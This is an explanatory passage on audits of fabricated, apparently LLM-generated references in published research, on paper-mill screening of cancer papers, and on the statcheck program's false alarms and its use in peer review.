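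Shah picked papers that already looked bad, so the three-in-seven result can't be generalized to all submissions. An interview can also be unfair to someone who is nervous or speaks little English, and written questions would suit some authors better. But authors don't need saved drafts to take part, and the method doesn't depend on which LLM they used or which detector version the journal has bought.

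An interview can't establish who chose the words, so it could not have enforced the Position Paper Track's rule. An author who worked out an argument carefully and had an LLM write it up would pass, while one who pasted in an argument without understanding it would probably fail. The chairs said they wanted to keep papers of the second kind away from reviewers.

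## Audits of papers already published

Researchers can also run automated checks on published papers. In 2026 three groups searched the literature for non-existent references, and a fourth searched cancer research for papers that resemble the work of paper mills. Their audits show how many such references and papers get past editors. However, a flag on a published paper can become public before anyone has asked the authors about it, a risk that checks on submissions mostly avoid.

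### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, became interested in fabricated references after he nearly published one. He told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references himself, but the journal's editor found one that did not exist. His team then checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. They published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

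The papers came out between January 2023 and February 2026 and contained 125.6 million references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index gives each article. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

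1. Look up the identifier and compare the record's details with those in the reference.
2. If they differ, apply a series of filters to remove harmless differences, such as abbreviated titles. An LLM did some of this work.
3. Search for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
4. If a database has the work, record a wrong identifier. If none does, count the reference as fabricated.

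Topaz said that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. If the software had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 real references, the team would have had 97,000 false flags and only a few thousand fabricated references. People independently checked the final results and found a predictive value of 91%. They used 500 records, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

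The team counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in January and February 2026. At a predictive value of 91%, about 360 of the references are probably real works, but these errors can't explain the increase. If they were spread evenly over the period, they would make up perhaps a third of the small 2023 count and very little of the later ones, so the true increase would be steeper than reported.

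Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, but 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. Eleven papers in one surgical journal shared the same two authors and contained 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria, which suggests a paper mill. Review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles. Topaz pointed out that reviews have longer reference lists, so a reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated than one elsewhere.

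The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate stayed flat throughout 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024. This delay fits the time papers written with ChatGPT would have needed to reach print, but Topaz's team could not establish the cause from the audit and also mentions paper mills and changes in indexing as possible explanations.

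### Measuring a total without naming anyone

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided having to decide which references were fabricated. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN (one for social science and law) and PubMed Central, and searched for the titles in large databases. Some searches always fail, because software misreads a title or the databases omit a work. Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happened before LLMs were in wide use and counted only the later excess:

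invented references ≈ *N*(*u* − *u*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of references, *u* the share that the software can't match, and *u*<sub>0</sub> the share it couldn't match before LLMs. Suppose *u*<sub>0</sub> was 1% and *u* is now 1.4%. In a million references, the software now fails to match 14,000. Before LLMs it would have failed to match 10,000, so the estimate is 4,000 invented references. The estimate doesn't show which 4,000 they are. If a journal sent a query about each of the 14,000, five in seven queries would be about ordinary failures. Like the correction for false positives in the AACR study, the method can therefore measure the size of the problem but can't justify accusing anyone.

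| Source | Estimated invented references, August 2025 | Share of all references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 3,353 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 478 | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 767 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 8,140 | 0.27% |

For the whole of 2025 the estimate is 146,932, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December.

The calculation also assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed at their old rate. If authors had started to cite more obscure sources, for example, the excess would include those. But the unmatched share was stable until late 2022, and it later rose most in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed the most signs of LLM writing. LLMs are therefore the most likely main cause of the increase.

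### Why the counts differ so much

The estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice what the Lancet audit found there in more than three years. *Nature*'s news team also found far more than the Lancet audit did. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how the team and Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers from five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked the publications by how many serious reference errors they had and how much these resembled an LLM's mistakes. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that apparently does not exist, the references in 22 were genuine, and 13 were unclear.

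Sixty-five of 4,000 publications is about one in 62, more than seven times the Lancet rate for the same year. Chance can't explain the gap, since with a sample of this size the true rate would be between about one in 80 and one in 48.

The biggest reason is probably that the Lancet team relied on PubMed identifiers. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference entered the audit only if a person or a publisher's software had attached a different article's identifier to it. The team left out 28.5 million references without identifiers, and many invented ones are probably among them. A reader commenting at Retraction Watch made this argument and gave an example from materials science, a 2025 article with at least nine apparently invented references, one of them attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". PubMed does not index the journal, so the audit could not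 have included the article.

The Nature sample also covered every subject and included books and conference proceedings. The Lancet team counted a reference as fabricated only when it had good evidence, so its filters probably removed some fabricated references along with the false alarms. The team measured how many of its flags were correct, but not how many fabricated references it missed.

Naddaf and Quill estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 contain invalid references. The estimate could be too low, because the software flagged a few hundred other publications as carrying some risk of invalid references and nobody checked them by hand. But Naddaf and Quill had no sample from before ChatGPT for comparison, so some of the 65 publications in which they found invalid references may contain the sort of mistakes people have always made.

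The Lancet team's short list is the most useful of the three for correcting the literature, because it names specific references and most of them are fabricated. The team's rate of one in 277 is a poor estimate of how common fabricated references are.

### Which authors, and whose names

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and month. Last authors, often the senior ones, had published 62% fewer earlier papers on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central if their paper contained unmatched references. Single authors and small teams had higher rates of unmatched references than large teams. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they find it harder to spot a plausible fabricated reference, and single authors have no co-author to notice one.

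The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This weighs against Brian Nosek's suggestion, about arXiv's ban, that most bad papers come from a few people, but it doesn't refute it, because Zhao and colleagues counted papers, not repeat offenders.

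LLMs also tend to credit famous researchers with work they never did. When an invented reference named a real scientist, that person had on average 69% more publications than scientists named in comparable real references, and was more often a man. An editor therefore shouldn't take a well-known name as a sign that a reference is genuine.

### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so 78.8% of all the invented references were in papers it accepted. At the time, moderators were not trying to audit reference lists, and arXiv had not announced its one-year ban.

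Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in those versions.

Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that his software flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. He sells the software, but his finding and the 85.3% figure could both be right, because the 85.3% covers only preprints that journals later published, not papers they rejected. Editors seem to keep invented references out of print mainly by rejecting weak papers, and they seldom remove the references from papers they accept.

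### Correction, retraction or silence

When the Lancet team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers (all but about 45). Many of the papers were only months old, and their publishers may not have known about the errors in their references. The figure therefore reflects how rarely anyone finds these errors after publication, more than how publishers respond to errors they know about.

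Naddaf and Quill describe one faulty reference that was corrected quickly. Guillaume Cabanac, who runs the Problematic Paper Screener, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited his preprint on tortured phrases with garbled details, including *Nature* as the journal and a wrong DOI. He reported the error on PubPeer in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it didn't affect the paper's conclusions.

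Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, would have retracted such a paper. They argue that authors are responsible for everything they publish and that retractions would make others check more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision to retract should depend on what the reference is cited to support. Topaz agrees, and would retract a paper like the one with 18 fabricated references, but he thinks a correction is enough for one or two that are incidental to the findings.

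Topaz's rule is better for the research record. Retracting every affected paper would withdraw more than 2,500 papers with one or two fabricated references, and many of their results may be sound. A few papers would also be retracted for citing works that do exist. But the rule should be stricter for reviews. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that in a review or a study of citation patterns, the cited works can be the data. If a review bases its conclusions on studies that don't exist, its authors have in effect published fabricated data, and a correction that deletes the references would leave the conclusions unsupported.

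Publishers say they already make such distinctions. Springer Nature's research-integrity director told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher corrects a paper when its authors can document what went wrong, for instance in a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. More often, he said, such references reflect broader problems with the content.

Topaz considers cleaning up old papers the hardest of his team's recommendations, because it is expensive and no institution wants to take full responsibility for it. The 2,810 papers his team has already found would be manageable. If an editor spent two hours on each, they would take about 5,600 hours, divided among many publishers. Searching the rest of the literature would take much longer.

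### Invented works in citation databases

An uncorrected reference can also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar includes some works only because they appear in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. An author who looks up an invented reference may find such an entry and conclude that the work exists, and an automated reference checker may make the same error.

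Their own method has this weakness, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. Once enough authors have copied an invented work, they stop counting it as fabricated, so the undercount will grow as copying spreads. A reference checker can avoid this by accepting only a record of the work itself, such as a publisher's page or a registered DOI that leads to the right paper.

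*AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, a news report by Lacsina, says that *Nature* found suspected paper-mill articles on cancer attracted significantly more citations than legitimate ones. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified 17 systematic reviews that each cited at least three paper-mill articles. A US federal rule of January 2023 cited one of these reviews when it added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attack. Other evidence may still support the rule, but anyone relying on that review should check which of its conclusions hold without the fraudulent articles.

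### Whether newer LLMs invent fewer references

An LLM that searches the literature before it answers should invent fewer references than one that relies only on its training, but there is little evidence on how much searching helps. Tay cites a 2024 test by Aljamaan and colleagues in which Elicit and SciSpace, tools built for academic searching, produced essentially no fabricated references, unlike ChatGPT, Bing and Perplexity. Bing and Perplexity also search the web, so searching alone did not prevent fabrication.

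Zhao and colleagues found that invented references kept increasing in 2025, although LLMs with search had become common. They suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed by making it easy to generate reference lists automatically. But the total can rise even while LLMs improve. If an LLM's error rate halves and three times as many authors use it to find references, the number of invented references goes up by half.

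The Lancet audit's latest figures don't settle the question either. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those that appeared in January 2026 mostly reflect the LLMs of mid-2025 or earlier. Researchers do not seem to have published a comparable test of models released in 2026. Such a test would be inexpensive. Researchers could ask each model the same questions with search switched on and off, then look up every reference.

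### 50,000 public reports in psychology

Topaz's most urgent recommendation is that publishers check references before peer review. Nobody has yet measured whether this improves published reference lists. The closest precedent is statcheck, a program psychologists wrote to find errors in reported statistics.

Psychology papers usually report a test result as a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the size and design of the study) and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so statcheck can recalculate it and compare it with the printed one. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, gives the made-up result F(1, 23) = 4.5, p = .23. The recalculated p-value is .045, below the usual threshold of .05, so a result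 reported as non-significant would be significant.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, Michèle Nuijten of Tilburg University, one of statcheck's developers, compares a mismatch to the sum 2 + 4 = 5. The sum is wrong, but any of the three numbers could be the mistake. If an author types a test statistic of 1.5 instead of 10.5, the p-value looks badly wrong even though it is correct.

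In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and nearly 700,000 results. Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer* describes how he posted the reports on PubPeer and alerted the authors by email. He posted a report even when statcheck found no errors, because he thought public review should also endorse sound work. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, was irritated to learn that her paper was under discussion and then read that it contained no errors. She said she could accept the process if statcheck was right 99% of the time, but not if it was right only 90%.

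statcheck was right much less often than that when it reported an error. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, explains one cause. Psychologists who measure the same people repeatedly often have to apply a correction that reduces the degrees of freedom and so usually raises the p-value. By custom, they print the corrected p-value next to the original degrees of freedom. statcheck recalculates from the original degrees of freedom, gets a lower p-value and reports an inconsistency. It therefore tends to flag authors who made the correction and pass those who wrongly left it out.

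In two of Schmidt's own papers, which were unusually bad cases, five flags were right and 30 were wrong. In a later test by the developers, which Schmidt reanalysed, the program flagged 48 of 1,120 results, and 29 of those flags (60%) were right. It also missed about half of the real inconsistencies. Even at that test's rate of 19 false alarms in 1,120 results, Hartgerink's 700,000 results would include about 12,000 false alarms, all of them public.

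In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (2016), the German Psychological Society protested that authors got no notice or chance to comment before the reports appeared, and that false reports were hard to remove. It wanted authors to see results first and false reports removed at once. In his reply, *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), Hartgerink acknowledged that statcheck sometimes makes mistakes and said he was rescanning the papers with a newer version. In May 2017, Schmidt wrote that even demonstrably wrong reports remained uncorrected.

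### The same program in peer review

Some journals adopted statcheck for manuscripts, which let authors fix errors before anyone else saw them. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) compared two of these journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not adopted it, using more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. The control journals matter because psychologists everywhere may have become more careful over those years. Both inconsistencies overall and the more serious ones that affect whether a result counts as significant fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck.

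Nuijten and Wicherts call this preliminary support. The journals chose to adopt the program, so they may also have become stricter in other ways. Nuijten helped write the program, but the researchers registered their analysis in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable result.

Statcheck misses some results, which adds some doubt to the error counts. Böschen shows that it overlooks a result if the author uses a semicolon instead of a comma, puts the degrees of freedom in square brackets or inserts an effect size before the p-value. If authors had started using such formats more often, the measured errors would have fallen without any improvement in the papers. Böschen chose his examples himself, so they don't show how often statcheck misses results, and he has written a competing program. In the statcheck developers' own test, though, the program failed to recognise 435 of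 the 1,120 results.

This is still the best evidence that an automated check can improve what journals print. A program that raised many false alarms caused a public dispute when its reports went straight onto PubPeer, but it seems to have helped when journals showed authors the results first. An author can then clear up a false alarm with a few minutes' work and an email. Reference checking should work at least as well when used this way, since authors can usually settle a query by sending a link to the work.

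### A quarter of a million cancer papers

In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent screening for fraud. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products, and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model then flagged 261,245 (9.9%) of 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024.

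A flag meant that a paper's title and abstract resembled those of retracted paper-mill papers, not that anyone had found false data. Scancar and colleagues point out that paper mills copy genuine work, so the model could flag the original as well as the imitation. They estimate that if a tenth of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 30% of the flags would be wrong.

The model's flag rate makes it possible to estimate that share instead of assuming it, with the formula used earlier for AACR's abstracts. The answer depends on which of the two validation sets supplies the error rates:

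| Validation set | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Estimated share from paper mills | Predictive value | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | 87% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 59% | 108,000 |
| Papers listed by image experts | 87% | 0.9% | 10.4% | 92% | 21,000 |

Both estimates may be too favourable, because the genuine papers in the validation sets were unlike most cancer research. Many came from four prestigious journals or from Nordic institutions. The model may make more mistakes on an ordinary paper from a provincial hospital.

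That matters most for researchers in China. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues argue that it isn't simply recognising Chinese authors' English, partly because 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed came from China. This is weak evidence, because China supplied 47% of all the validation papers and probably very few of the genuine ones, so about nine in ten of the paper-mill papers must have been Chinese. The model would therefore miss mostly Chinese papers even if it was biased against them. To test for bias, the researchers would need a large set of verified genuine papers by ordinary Chinese research groups, which they recommend for future work.

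The researchers reported totals by country, publisher and type of cancer, and did not accuse individual authors. This is fairer than posting a report on every paper, but it can still make readers suspicious of a whole country's research. QUT (2026), the Australian university where part of the team works, stressed that the flagged papers were not confirmed as fraudulent. Lacsina also says so clearly, but someone who reads only the headline of Lacsina's report could easily conclude that 250,000 cancer studies are fake. Nobody seems to have measured how such announcements affect trust in cancer research.

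Three journals are now testing the model on submissions. People make every decision, and the journals never reject a paper because of the model alone. They don't tell authors about a flag, so that paper mills can't learn which templates to change. This secrecy is justified, but it also prevents honest authors from responding to the suspicion. The journals could reduce that harm by requesting the raw data for flagged papers without mentioning the model. Honest authors could then clear up the doubt without paper mills learning anything about their templates.
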